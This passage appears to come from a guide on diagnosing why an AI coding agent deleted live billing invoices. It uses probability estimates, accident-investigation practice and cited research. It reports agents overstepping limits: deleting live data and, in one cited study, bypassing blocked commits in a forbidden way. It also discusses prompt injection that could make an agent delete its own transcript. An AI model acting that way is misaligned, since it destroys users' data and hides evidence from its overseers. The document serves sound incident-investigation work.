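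The investigator has to leave the lost finding out of the calculation rather than assume that the agent never noticed the live data. That assumption would leave the figure for a broad reading at 0.5 but raise the figure for a false picture from 0.05 to 0.95. The result would be 54% for a false picture and 36% for a broad reading, which reverses the diagnosis because of a record nobody has seen. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026) describes the same error in the diagnosis of network faults, where the true cause loses support because nobody recorded a symptom it produced.

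Their analysis assumes that records go missing by chance. If an attacker's planted text could have made the agent delete the transcript, a missing transcript is evidence of an injection. For example, if the transcript were five times as likely to disappear after an injection as after any other cause, its absence would raise the probability of an injection from 7% to about 28%.

### Weak points in the calculation

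No one has measured how often each cause leads to a deletion. The Forensic Science Regulator allows experts to assign probabilities from experience when they lack data, but requires them to say so. An investigator can also check whether the result holds under other plausible numbers. If the prior for a false picture doubles to 0.60 and the others shrink in proportion, the probability of a broad reading given all three findings is still 69%.

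Taking priors from published incidents can make the diagnosis worse. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, 27 of the 67 incidents with coding agents (40%) are prompt injections, and using that share as the prior would make an injected instruction the leading diagnosis in the fictional case, at 57%. But Wang and colleagues point out that most of these injections are researchers' demonstrations, while actual harm came mostly from the agents' own decisions. An investigator of a real loss therefore needs priors from incidents that caused harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, makes this easier by separating harm that occurred from attacks that researchers only showed to be possible.

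The likelihood of 0.02 for an ineffective prohibition also depends on how thoroughly the investigator searched. It is reasonable here because the search covered the rule file and every message. If the investigator had checked only the agent's context at the moment of deletion, 0.5 might be a better value, because a ban that never reached the agent, or that compaction removed, would be missing from that context. An ineffective prohibition would then have a probability of 20%, and a broad reading 65%.

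Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, for any given cause, the findings are independent. The folder listing let the agent write in its trace that the invoices were live, so the listing and the trace count as one finding. If the investigator counted them separately and used the same likelihoods twice, the probability of a false picture would fall from 6% to less than 1% with no new evidence. The Regulator warns that such double-counting overstates the strength of evidence.

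### How to report a combined cause

The calculation also treats the five causes as mutually exclusive, but a deletion can have more than one, so the investigator can add a row for a combination. In the case with the lost transcript, suppose the investigator gives a broad reading combined with a false picture a prior of 0.10, taking 0.05 from each separate cause, and the same likelihoods as a false picture alone. The probabilities are then 42% for a broad reading alone, 33% for a false picture alone and 13% for both. The probability that a broad reading was involved is 56%, and the probability that a false picture was involved is 46%. These add up to more than 100% because both include the combination.

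With five causes there are 26 possible combinations of two or more, so adding a row for each soon becomes impractical. Accident investigators more often examine each factor separately. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) stopped naming a single cause after a tribunal criticised its predecessor in 1983 for listing only a pilot's action. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, one of these would probably not have happened:

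- the accident
- consequences as serious as the actual ones
- another contributing factor

The ATSB first tests whether the factor existed and then whether it had an influence. "Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66%.

With the full records, a report on the deleted invoices could list three contributing factors:

- The agent read "the test environment" as including everything in the folder.
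- The live billing service stored its invoices there.
- The agent's account had permission to delete them.

Removing any one of these would probably have saved the invoices. The harness also did not prompt for confirmation, but the developer might have agreed without reading the list of folders. The ATSB would call the missing prompt an "other factor that increased risk", a category that includes factors whose contribution investigators can't establish.

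Listing the conditions alongside the agent's error also fits Ezell and colleagues' view that an agent's cognitive errors are closest to the incident but arise from the system and its context. Some research on failures of AI systems keeps only one error for each run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, calls an error decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run, and keeps the earliest if several qualify. That makes a program easier to score, but an incident report that did the same would lose the other opportunities for a fix.

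The 80% for a broad reading is the probability that this explanation is true, not the agent's share of the blame. The ATSB avoids ranking contributing factors by importance, partly because readers may take a ranking as a division of blame.

Investigators may also disagree about which errors mattered. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the harmful steps in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper keeps each expert's reasons and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. For an important loss, two or three people could assign the likelihoods separately and report the range of results.

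### When to answer "cannot be determined"

The ATSB tells its investigators to say when the evidence is too thin for an estimate, and not to call the factor "unlikely", because that would suggest there is evidence against it. In the case with the full transcript, the investigator can call a false picture very unlikely because the agent's note is evidence against one. An injected instruction also has a probability below 10%, but mostly because its prior was low. Until someone reads the rest of the setup guide, the report should say that the investigator could not rule out an injection.

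An investigator may fail to identify the cause even with enough evidence to do so. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tested this with AI agents that diagnosed faults in 60 simulated organisms. The available experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of them, including 39 in which other faults had at first fitted the observations too. In the remaining seven, no available experiment could separate the rival explanations. Even when the experiments were enough to identify the fault, the agents were right only about 30% of the time.

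Before writing "cannot be determined", the investigator should therefore look for a test for which the remaining explanations predict different results. A single recorded run may not be enough, so *DiagEval* (2026) restarts failed runs from selected points. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating why models misbehave, gives an example with Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to commit some code, but existing errors blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs it bypassed them in a forbidden way. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it believed it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised this when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

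In the case with the lost transcript, investigators could replay the task and let the agent see that the invoices are live. The result could show whether the agent had wrongly believed they weren't live or had interpreted its instructions broadly.

"Cannot be determined" is the right answer if no cause reaches the chosen standard, such as the ATSB's 66%, under any plausible set of numbers, and no available test could change that. Tang and colleagues included a catch-all category in their list of causes partly to discourage speculation. But a report can usually say more than that. With the transcript lost, a broad reading and a false picture together still have a probability of 89%, so the investigator can narrow the cause to those two and recommend a fix that covers both. The harness could, for example, show who owns the files and ask for confirmation before deleting them. The finding might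 read:

"The agent deleted the folders it had planned to delete, and we found no instruction not to. It probably either read the request too broadly or did not know that the invoices were live. We cannot determine which, because the harness deleted the transcript after 30 days."
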